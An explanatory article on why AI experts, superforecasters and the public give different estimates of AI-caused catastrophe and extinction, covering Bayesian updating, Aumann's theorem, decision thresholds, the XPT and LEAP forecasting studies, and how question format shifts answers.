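# Factual and value disagreement between AI experts and laypeople about catastrophic risk

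## What does it mean to separate factual from value disagreement about risk?

Since about 2023, the debate over whether artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, or even human extinction, has spread from a small research community into general politics. Individual estimates of the danger vary enormously, and AI researchers, skilled forecasters and ordinary survey respondents also differ as groups in their answers to what looks like the same question. Some of this disagreement may be factual, about what will happen, and some may be about values, meaning how bad an outcome would be and how much risk is acceptable. The distinction matters because evidence can in principle settle a factual dispute, while people who disagree about acceptable risk may still disagree even if their forecasts converge.

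Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on the neural networks behind modern AI, but their estimates of the probability that AI will wipe out humanity, usually called P(doom), differ by a factor of at least ten. Hinton puts it at 10% to 20% within the next few decades, according to DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, a Chinese report on an October 2026 interview with the *Guardian*. LeCun put it below 1% in a 2023 post cited in Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025).

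Most research on the subject compares groups of people, and three groups recur. A *domain expert* has professional or research knowledge of AI or of another catastrophic risk, such as pandemics or nuclear war. Studies define expertise differently, so an expert in one may not qualify in another. A *superforecaster* is a generalist, usually not an AI specialist, with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. *The public*, or laypeople, means survey respondents chosen without regard to expertise or forecasting record. Which group is most worried, and by how much, depends on the question.

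### Four ways a gap can arise

Two people may give different numbers because they are answering different questions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists human extinction, permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilization among the outcomes people mean by "doom", and notes that there is no standard method for estimating its probability. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Humanity could lose control of AI and still survive. Time horizons vary as well: Hinton speaks of decades, while others speak of the next ten years or set no date. Even one person's numbers can be hard to compare. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts Hinton at about 50%, several times the figure from the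 interview. He may have changed his mind, or the two numbers may refer to different events, and nobody can tell which without an agreed event and date. Researchers can test for this by asking everyone about the same event, with the same deadline and answer format. If the gap shrinks, differences in the question were producing part of it.

To try to remove this ambiguity, the forecasting studies define a *catastrophe* as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within a short period, and they treat extinction as a separate question. The broader term *existential catastrophe* covers extinction and any collapse from which humanity never recovers.

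Another possibility is that one person has information, meaning evidence or arguments, that they could share with the other. *The Economics of p(doom)* summarizes Field's survey as finding that experts disagree partly because they have had different amounts of exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. This suggests that information matters, though people who already worry about AI probably seek out more of those ideas. If information is the cause, the two sides' estimates should move closer once they have shared what they know. If the estimates stay apart, information could still be the cause, because some of what an expert knows comes from years of working with AI systems, and an afternoon's briefing may not convey it.

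People can also start from different priors, the probabilities they hold before weighing the evidence at hand. The telltale sign is that two people accept the same evidence, understand each other's arguments, and move in the same direction on hearing them, but still end up far apart.

Finally, they may hold different values. In the clearest case, two people agree on every probability but recommend different policies because one cares more about avoiding the outcome or about the cost of preventing it. Researchers rarely see this case because people usually differ in both their probability estimates and their values.

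### Bayes' rule and the gap that survives

The claim that a gap can outlast a complete exchange of evidence follows from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability. It is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.20/0.80, or 1 to 4. The rule is then

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

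where "posterior" means after the evidence, and the *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Updating* (2022) works through the example of a medical test for a condition that affects 0.5% of people. The test comes out positive for 99% of those who have the condition and 2% of those who don't, so a positive result multiplies the odds of having it by a likelihood ratio of about 50. The patient's odds are still only 1 to 4, because they started so low.

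Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 1% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe this century, and Omar thinks there is a 20% chance. They see the same new evidence and agree that it is five times as probable if the catastrophe is coming as it is if not. Ruth's odds go from 1/99 to 5/99, which is a probability of 4.8%. Omar's go from 1/4 to 5/4, a probability of 55.6%. Although both reasoned correctly from the same evidence, the gap between their estimates has grown from 19 percentage points to about 51.

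| Likelihood ratio of the shared evidence | Ruth | Omar | Gap in percentage points | Omar's odds ÷ Ruth's odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence yet | 1% | 20% | 19 | about 25 |
| 5 (points toward catastrophe) | 4.8% | 55.6% | 50.7 | about 25 |
| 1/5 (points away from it) | 0.2% | 4.8% | 4.6 | about 25 |
| 1,000 (overwhelming) | 91.0% | 99.6% | 8.6 | about 25 |

The last column never changes because both people multiply their odds by the same number. The gap in percentage points is therefore a poor measure of whether a discussion has worked. It shrinks when Ruth and Omar see evidence against catastrophe, which looks like persuasion, and grows when they see evidence for it, which looks like polarization, though their odds still differ by the same factor. Very strong evidence does bring both near certainty, so differing priors cause little trouble in fields with plentiful data, but nobody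 has data of that kind on human extinction.

The figure of 25 also shows how much information it would take to explain the gap if Ruth and Omar had started with the same prior. Omar would need strong evidence, unknown to Ruth, that is about 25 times as probable if catastrophe is coming as it is if not.

### Why lasting disagreement needs explaining

A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann makes persistent disagreement more puzzling than it seems. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

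*Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (Aaronson, 2015) gives a small example of how people can share information by stating only their probabilities. A stranger is equally likely to be an old man, an old woman, a young man or a young woman. You learn the stranger's sex, and a friend learns the stranger's age. Suppose the stranger is an old woman. When asked for the probability that the stranger is a woman, you say 100% and your friend says 50%. On hearing your answer, your friend can work out what you must have learned and moves to 100% too, even though you gave no reasons.

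The general proof is similar. Your estimate is the same in every situation compatible with what you and your friend commonly know, whatever your private reason for it. It must therefore equal the estimate you would give if you knew only that you were in one of those situations. The same holds for your friend, so if you both started with the same prior, your estimates must be equal.

When honest people openly keep disagreeing, an assumption of Aumann's agreement theorem has failed. They may have different priors. One of them may not be reasoning as Bayes' rule requires, or may suspect the other of not doing so. Or their estimates may never have become common knowledge, though this explanation seems weak for public figures such as Hinton and LeCun. The objection that the theorem is too idealized doesn't help much either. *Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) reviews later results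 showing that people still shouldn't knowingly disagree by much even if they don't know each other's exact estimates, aren't certain of each other's honesty or aren't perfect reasoners. Limited time for talking is also a weak explanation, because Aaronson proved that the number of messages two such people need to reach approximate agreement does not depend on how much each of them knows.

Cowen and Hanson illustrate the theory with John and Mary, who both glimpse a car speeding away and disagree about its age. If Mary has perfect eyesight and John is nearsighted, Mary can give her own impression more weight, but then John should give Mary's more weight as well. Applied to AI, this suggests that laypeople who accept that experts are better judges of the risk should move toward the experts' views. But people dispute who the better judges are. Domain experts know the systems, while superforecasters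 can point to a record of accurate predictions on other subjects. A member of the public may also suspect that people who work on AI have reasons to exaggerate or downplay the danger.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers describes doing something like what the theory recommends. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) writes that he had worried more about climate change than about AI, but knew that many very intelligent people disagreed and that he had given the risk from AI much less thought. He took that as a reason to look into the matter properly.

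The theory also implies that two ideal reasoners with a common prior cannot predict the direction in which the other will next disagree. If John says a car is six years old and Mary replies that it is three, Mary should not be able to foresee that John's next answer will be above three. In ordinary arguments, including arguments about AI, people can nearly always predict this, which is a sign that they are not ideal reasoners with a common prior.

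Lasting disagreement does not prove a difference in priors, though. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman points out that Aumann's proof also needs assumptions about what people know of one another, for instance that they commonly know which prior they share and that each of them updates on it in the standard way. If any of these assumptions is relaxed a little, Lederman can construct cases in which two people share a prior, reason correctly, commonly know each other's estimates and still differ. Scientists who trained together and have argued for decades might be in that position.

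### Is a prior a fact or a value?

Priors are hard to classify as either factual beliefs or values. A prior about extinction resembles a factual belief because it is a probability for an event in the world, and some priors will turn out to have been better than others. But it is more like a value in that people hold it before considering the evidence at hand, so experts and laypeople with different priors cannot settle their disagreement simply by looking at that evidence together.

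Philosophers disagree about whether an internally consistent prior can be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes subjective Bayesians, who permit any such prior, and objective Bayesians, who also require priors to be free from bias and would spread belief evenly over certain possibilities unless there is reason not to. Economists have mostly not let priors differ from person to person. In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) asks why economists let preferences differ between people but not probabilities, when the standard theory derives both separately for each individual.

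Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argues against treating priors as a matter of taste. He imagines two astronomers who have identical data, but one believes the universe is finite and the other believes it is infinite. If they disagree because their priors differ, each must ask where their own prior came from. The obvious sources are genes and upbringing, and the beliefs these produce don't depend on the size of the universe. To keep their own prior, each astronomer must think it came from a process that tracked the truth better than the process that produced the other's, and ordinary science gives little support for that.

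The argument works against people who treat a gut feeling about AI as beyond question, but it is weaker when the "prior" summarizes a judgment about which past cases are relevant. Ruth may start from the record of past technologies, none of which exterminated humanity, and Omar from cases in which a more capable species displaced a less capable one. Each can give reasons for the choice, and they can argue about which precedent fits. Their disagreement is factual in a sense, but no single observation is likely to settle it.

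### Where values enter the decision

Weather forecasters have a simple model for turning a probability into a decision. Suppose that a precaution costs *C* and that, without it, the bad event would cause a loss *L*. The precaution is worth taking when the probability of the event times the loss exceeds the cost:

*p* × *L* > *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C*/*L*

A precaution is worth taking when the probability of the loss is greater than the precaution's cost divided by the possible loss. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson give the example of a precaution that costs one tenth of the possible loss, so a user should act whenever the forecast probability is above 0.1.

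Ruth's estimate of 1% and Omar's of 20% can support the same policy. If a catastrophe would be 200 times as costly as the safety measure that would prevent it, the measure is justified when the probability of catastrophe exceeds 0.5%, so both favor it. If the catastrophe would be only 50 times as costly, the threshold is 2%, and only Omar favors it. Whether their disagreement about probability affects policy therefore depends on the stakes. Shared evidence can also widen that disagreement while leading them to the same policy. The evidence in the earlier example raises Ruth's estimate to 4.8% and Omar's to 55.6%, which are further apart in percentage points, but both now exceed 2%, so both favor the measure.

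Values mainly affect *C* and *L*. Two people who both put the risk at 1% will recommend different things if one sets the loss at 200 and the other at 50. How large *L* should be for extinction is an ethical question. Gowers reasons that cutting the risk by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation, a figure that counts only people alive today. Including future generations would make it far larger.

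The threshold also depends on facts. The simple rule assumes that the precaution removes all of the risk. If it removes only a quarter, the threshold becomes four times as high, and a loss of 200 again gives 2%. Someone who opposes a law on AI may therefore care about extinction as much as its supporters do but doubt that the law would help. *The Economics of p(doom)*, from March 2025, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI had given estimates of roughly 10% to 25% while their firms continued development. These estimates don't show whether they valued the benefits very highly or believed that stopping on their own would not lower the risk.

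### How values leak into the number itself

So far the probability has been one thing and the values another. When a real person answers a survey they can run together.

One way values can affect risk estimates is through the definition of the event. Suppose that AI systems came to run the world and people lived comfortably under them but could never regain control. Whether this counts as a catastrophe depends on how much one values human self-government. Two people could therefore expect the same future and report different P(doom) estimates. If a question leaves "existential catastrophe" undefined, their moral disagreement will appear as a difference in forecast.

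People also use numbers to express worry. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that Hinton's figure rested on neither science nor research. According to DoNews, Hinton replied that the figure was meant to convey that something extremely serious might really happen, not to predict it, and compared it to being told that a car has a 10% chance of rolling over, in which case you wouldn't get in. That comparison is as much about how much risk is acceptable as about how likely the harm is. Hinton's reply gives some support to *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026), which treats such estimates as made-up numbers. Still, a rough number that means "too high to ignore" is informative, provided that nobody puts it into Bayes' rule as if it were a measured frequency. A demand for proof can also hide a value judgment, because how much evidence someone wants before acting depends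 partly on which mistake they would rather make. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opposing arguments about AI risk, finds speakers divided over standards of evidence and over whether precaution is premature or already overdue.

In motivated reasoning, what people want to be true shapes what they find probable. Cowen and Hanson cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. People whose salaries depend on AI have a reason to find the danger small, and people who have built careers on warning about it have a reason to find it large. Both may be unaware of this influence and sincerely report their conclusions as estimates of fact.

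## How far apart are experts, superforecasters and the public?

The usual baseline for the size of the gap is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats, climate change or long-run risk in general. The organizers wanted to measure how high each group rated the risks, and to see whether people who disagreed would move closer together if they had months to argue and could earn money by persuading one another.

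Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that the team spent about six months on definitions before asking anyone for an estimate. The team defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a world population below 5,000.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's. They then revised their forecasts in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organizers put superforecasters and experts on the same teams. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. At every stage, participants explained their probabilities in writing, producing more than five million words in total.

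### Paying for forecasts nobody can check

Participants could win money for persuasion and for accuracy. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the organizers paid the winners. For the short-range questions, the institute held money back for accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030, using a proper scoring rule, which is a payment formula that gives people the best expected reward for stating what they really believe. The best-known rule of this kind charges a penalty of (*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the true probability is *q* expects to lose

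*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

and this is smallest when *p* = *q*, so there is nothing to gain by exaggerating.

A bonus for accuracy doesn't work for forecasts of extinction, because nobody could collect it after an extinction, and survival would give the judges almost no evidence about who was right. If one forecaster puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3% and another at 0.38%, their probabilities of survival are 97% and 99.62%. Survival would therefore favor the second forecaster by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.03.

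For the long-range questions, the organizers therefore used *reciprocal scoring*. Participants gave their own view, then predicted the superforecasters' and experts' answers, and the organizers rewarded them for coming close. The hope is that guessing the considered opinion of a well-informed group requires thinking carefully about the question itself. The choice of group matters. Karger remarks that if you had to guess what a random New Yorker thinks about a complicated question, you might just say 50%.

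Karger also describes an experiment that supports the method. The researchers divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups of 500. One group had no incentive to be accurate, one earned money under a proper scoring rule, and one earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two groups with incentives did about equally well, and both beat the group without incentives. The questions were short-range, so the experiment can't show that the method improves forecasts about 2100. The tournament's headline figures are in any case the participants' own views, which carried no reward for accuracy.

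### The 2022 forecasts

The table gives each group's median forecast, which is the middle answer when all the answers are in order. The any-cause figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), and the AI figures come from a summary that Hadshar wrote with the institute. The expert figures for any cause include experts of every kind, while those for AI include only the AI experts, about 30 people.

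| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' odds ÷ superforecasters' odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.5 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6.3 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% | 6.3 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8.1 |

In percentage points, the groups were further apart on AI than on any other risk, but both put the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004%. Karger takes this as evidence against the idea that experts inflate every small probability. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a 2023 critique of the tournament, notes that the groups also gave similar answers on global warming and on how often the World Health Organization would declare emergencies, where there was plenty of past data. They diverged on events that had never happened, such as global nuclear war,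 engineered pandemics and an AI catastrophe, where differing priors should matter most.

The groups disagreed less about AI progress than about its consequences. The experts' median forecast for the arrival of advanced AI was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. But the AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

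A follow-up survey tested how much of the risk gap came from timelines. It asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The ratio of the two groups' odds fell only from about 9 to about 6. Most of the disagreement, then, was about what would happen once such systems existed. (The follow-up did not repeat the tournament's detailed definition of extinction, so the comparison is rough.)

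Both groups also gave AI the largest share when they divided an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 extra researchers, among the risks. But when the organizers asked how to split $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything, superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk after the tournament and put AI second. The eightfold difference between the groups' estimates of the odds of extinction therefore had little effect on where they thought extra money should go.

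### Four months of argument

In the final journal version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude that neither side changed the other's forecasts much. The clearest exception was human extinction from AI by 2100. In the initial private forecasts, the median was 6% among AI experts and 0.5% among superforecasters. By the end, both medians had fallen, to 3% and 0.38%, so the two groups did not meet in the middle. The gap halved from 5.5 to about 2.6 percentage points, but the ratio of the odds fell only from about 13 to about 8.

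Even this movement may not be due to persuasion, since news about AI during those months could have influenced the experts. The result passes a conventional test of statistical significance only if the forecasts are independent, which they weren't, because the participants had been arguing in teams. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters, so the final group differed somewhat from the original one. Karger thinks that those who left probably wouldn't have changed their minds much.

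Participants had their own explanations. One doubted that anonymous comment threads suited such complicated subjects and had wanted to set up calls. Another never got to know the dozen usernames on their team, and spent 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, complained that the discussion had to cover 59 questions instead of a few central ones. Karger recalls unproductive exchanges in which experts cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk and superforecasters replied that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence.

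Karger and colleagues suspect that poor conditions for debate don't fully explain the disagreement, so better conditions might not resolve it. They suggest that participants behaved less like people weighing evidence by Bayes' rule than like people looking to confirm their views, which is easier when nobody will ever prove them wrong. In support, they report that the participants most convinced of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were. Different priors alone could explain the extreme long-range forecasts, but they don't so easily explain the overestimates of other people's worry.

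When the institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, they mostly hadn't changed their minds, although ChatGPT had come out a month after the tournament ended.

### What AI researchers say in surveys

The XPT's experts volunteered for a four-month project. Katja Grace's surveys at AI Impacts, a research group, instead send a questionnaire to a defined population, people who have published AI research. In the 2023 survey, the median probability that respondents gave to AI causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%.

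The gap between the median and the mean shows how divided the researchers were. Half of them answered 5% or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 27% for the mean to reach 16.2%. Readers who see only the median miss these higher estimates, and those who see only the mean could think a typical researcher puts the risk at one in six.

The 5% figure is not directly comparable with the XPT experts' 3%, because Grace's survey counts disempowerment without extinction and the tournament does not. Estimates are much higher when the threshold for catastrophe is lower. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a study of 272 people that used several rounds of questions, experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had more than a 10% chance of causing "catastrophic outcomes" by 2030. Those outcomes could include a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, whereas the XPT defines a catastrophe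 as at least about 800 million deaths.

Even when the population is well defined, a survey's results depend on who replies. Only 17% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted for its 2022 survey took part. Suppose one researcher in five puts the risk at 20% and the rest put it at 1%. If everybody answered, the mean would be 4.8% and the median 1%. If worried researchers were three times as likely to answer, the mean would rise to about 9% and the median would stay at 1%. If they were five times as likely, they would make up more than half of the sample, and the median would rise to 20%. Nobody knows whether worry made researchers more or less likely to reply, or by how much.

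### Who counts as an expert

About 500 people applied to take part in the XPT, and analysts sorted them by publications and work history. Of the 80 they chose as experts, 32 worked on AI, 15 on long-run risks in general, 12 each on biological and nuclear risk, and 9 on climate. They ranged from well-published researchers at leading AI laboratories to graduate students and think tank staff. Karger calls the group a convenience sample and says it is hard to tell whom it represents.

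Many of the experts came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long treated AI as a possible extinction risk. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. And 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year on work related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. These experts knew the arguments better, but many had also chosen their work because they already found the arguments convincing.

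McCluskey made a different complaint, having dealt with no participants who seemed to have substantial expertise in machine learning, the technology behind modern AI. This group probably wasn't typical, since the sample included published AI researchers and McCluskey met only a small fraction of the 169 participants. If it was typical, the gap would be between generalists and people who study risk, with the people who build AI mostly missing. Even if it wasn't, some superforecasters might have heard very little from a machine learning specialist in four months of discussion.

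The measured gap between experts and the public depends on who counts as an expert. People who fear that AI will end in disaster have a reason to work on AI safety, and people who expect it to do a great deal of good have a reason to build it. Either way, they come to count as experts. A panel of safety researchers will therefore probably be more worried than a panel of engineers, even if the two know exactly the same things. There is no neutral panel to compare them with, because nearly everyone who knows a lot about AI chose to learn about it.

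Selection affected the superforecasters too. Three of them told Karger that they didn't want to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks, so those who did join may have been more worried than superforecasters in general. Conversely, Karger suggests that the most worried experts might have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend about 50 hours forecasting them. If both effects were real, the true gap between the two populations is wider than the one in the table.

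Skilled forecasters also disagree among themselves. In summer 2022, users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 6%, almost three times the XPT superforecasters' figure. *The Extinction Tournament* suggests that this is because Metaculus attracts people who already worry about existential risk. Track records don't settle whether to trust the experts or the superforecasters, because the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 XPT questions with known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

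### The risk forecasts of 2026

Since 2025 the institute has run a broader study, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same people questions about AI every month to track how their opinions change. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the panel includes 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, 60 superforecasters, and about 1,400 members of the public, whose answers the institute weights to match the US population. The institute plans to run the panel for three years. After launch, it corrected a reporting error in its first results, according to the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

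The ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, asked about catastrophe using the XPT's definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median answers for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Here are those medians next to the 2022 ones.

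| AI catastrophe by | LEAP experts, slow progress (2026) | LEAP experts, rapid progress (2026) | XPT AI experts (2022) | XPT superforecasters (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.35% | 0.01% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5% | 0.73% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 12% | 2.13% |

In 2022, the AI experts gave a single estimate covering every possible speed of progress. An expert in 2026 who thinks faster progress means more risk should have an overall estimate between the slow-progress and rapid-progress figures, which for 2100 are 2% and 10%. The 2022 experts' estimate of 12% is above this range. The 2% estimate for slow progress is almost exactly what superforecasters gave in 2022.

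So there is no sign that four years of fast progress made experts more alarmed about catastrophe by 2100. However, the panels contain different people, and medians from two conditional questions don't combine exactly into one overall median. Experts might have become calmer, but it is more likely that the 2022 sample was unusually worried from the start, given that many of the XPT's experts came from effective altruism and LEAP recruited widely.

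The 2026 experts' forecasts for the rest of the century also depended on the speed of AI progress. In the rapid-progress scenario, their median forecast for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15%, and the typical expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI, compared with about 30% in the slow-progress scenario. Those who attributed most of the risk to AI argued that it would be involved in almost any disaster. Others answered that nuclear war and pandemics are dangerous enough on their own. Forecasters also disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before one could kill 10% of humanity.

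All three groups also estimated the probability that AI would cause a much smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than experts, though the reverse was true of AI catastrophe in 2022. Forecasters were mostly thinking of cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure. People can doubt that AI will cause extinction and still expect it to cause serious accidents.

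### Timelines have drawn together

The eighth wave, from April 20 to May 11, 2026, asked when AGI would arrive, this time defined as AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work for no more than five times the cost. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. In 2022, when advanced AI was defined differently, the superforecasters had expected it 14 years later than the experts did.

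Superforecasters also expected AI to reach a nearer milestone sooner than experts or the public did. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, tracks the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. The median superforecaster expected AI to succeed at eight-hour tasks 80% of the time in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037. Experts expected the longest task AI could complete at that success rate to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, and superforecasters expected 3.5. AI was already close to those forecasts while the survey was still open. On May 8, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

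The panel's answers about AI's overall importance show the same convergence. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists rated the effect they expected AI to have by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's ten-level scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. The gap between experts and superforecasters halved in nine months, although no one had arranged a debate between them. The public's average hardly moved, so it fell further below those of both other groups.

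These shifts concern what AI will be able to do and how much it will matter. The 2022 follow-up suggests that people who agreed on both would still disagree widely about the risk of extinction.

### Differences inside each group

Comparing medians hides both the disagreement within each group and the uncertainty of its individual members. According to a summary of *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's experts expected AI to have major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about the speed of change. Individual experts were also unsure. In the panel's eighth wave, assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would arrive by 2039 and a 25% chance that it would arrive after 2065.

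In the XPT, estimates of AI risk varied widely within groups as well as between them. The fifth of AI experts who were best at reciprocal scoring, which means predicting what others would say, gave a median of 3% for AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for AI experts as a whole. For AI extinction, their median was 0.24%, closer to the superforecasters' 0.38% than to the 3% for all AI experts. This subgroup had only five people, so its exact figures mean little, but superforecasters showed the same pattern. The best fifth of them, 16 people, put AI extinction at 0.088%, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters.

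People who are good at predicting others' forecasts (reciprocal scoring) may be better forecasters in general, in which case their low risk estimates deserve extra weight. Hadshar cautions that superforecasters did better than experts at this task only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with one another for years.

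Well-known experts can differ from each other by a larger ratio than the XPT's experts and superforecasters did on either AI question. Hinton's estimate, for example, is at least ten times LeCun's. Expertise in AI is therefore some guide to a person's likely estimate, but a much weaker one than the phrase "experts believe" implies.

### More worried than whom?

Experts are more worried than superforecasters about AI catastrophe, but in general attitude surveys they are less worried about AI than the public. In LEAP's eighth wave, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. An expert can expect AI to do more good than harm and still think there is a 10% chance of disaster.

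The public's position is less clear. The XPT's organizers surveyed several hundred people online, whose median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' and the experts' estimates. The median fell to a tiny fraction of that when the answer format changed. In the 2026 panel, laypeople were the least likely to expect a serious AI accident and the least hopeful about AI. Much of their pessimism seems to concern ordinary life. Of the laypeople, 39% expect AI to make people worse at difficult decisions, and two thirds expect it to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, as do 68.4% of experts.

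## How much of the gap comes from the way the question is asked?

When the XPT's organizers asked members of the public for the percentage chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 2%. When they later asked the same sample for a "1-in-X" chance, the median fell to 1 in 30 million. If the answer format can change one group's median this much, some of the gap between experts and the public may also come from how people turn a vague sense of danger into a number.

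### Why small probabilities are hard to state

Few people have much practice with probabilities below 1%. In daily life, percentages mostly describe things like rain or election results, where the probability is usually far from 0% or 100%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that people who state a low probability often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. He gave the example of a *New York Times* journalist asking Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, about the chance of extinction from AI. As Karger recalls, Khan said she was an optimist and then put the chance at about 15%, five times the median estimate of the XPT's AI experts.

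A survey form that accepts only whole percentages makes the problem worse. Someone who thinks a risk is 1 in 10,000 has to write either 0% or 1%. If 100 people hold that belief and ten of them round up, their mean answer is 0.1%, ten times what they believe, and their median answer is 0%. The XPT accepted smaller numbers. If it hadn't, the superforecasters' median for AI extinction, 0.38%, would have become 0% or 1%. At 1%, the experts' odds would have been about three times the superforecasters' instead of eight times.

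Answers of 50% can also be misleading. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (1999) that some respondents write "50%" in the sense of "fifty-fifty", meaning that they have no idea. When most people's estimates are tiny, a few such answers can greatly raise the mean. If 95 people out of 100 put a risk at 0.1% and the other five write 50% because they don't know, the mean is 2.6% but the median is still 0.1%. Such answers may account for part of the gap between the mean and the median in surveys of AI researchers, though a researcher who writes 50% may well mean it.

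### The same question in two formats

The organizers recruited 912 college graduates for the public survey through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Their answers in percentages were so close to those of the experts and superforecasters that Karger first thought the team could have just asked random people on the internet.

In the follow-up, the organizers first showed people a list of events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Respondents then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of extinction. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the gap between the XPT's experts and superforecasters on the same events.

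| Extinction by 2100 | Public, in percent | Public, "1 in X" | Reduction | Experts' odds ÷ superforecasters' odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold | 6.3 |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold | 8.1 |

The two answers about AI would justify very different policies. With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a 1-in-30-million chance means about 270.

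The experiment changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't show which change lowered the estimates. Asking people again may also have suggested that their first answers were too high. A cleaner design would randomly assign people to answer in percentages or as "1 in X", with or without examples, and ask each person only once.

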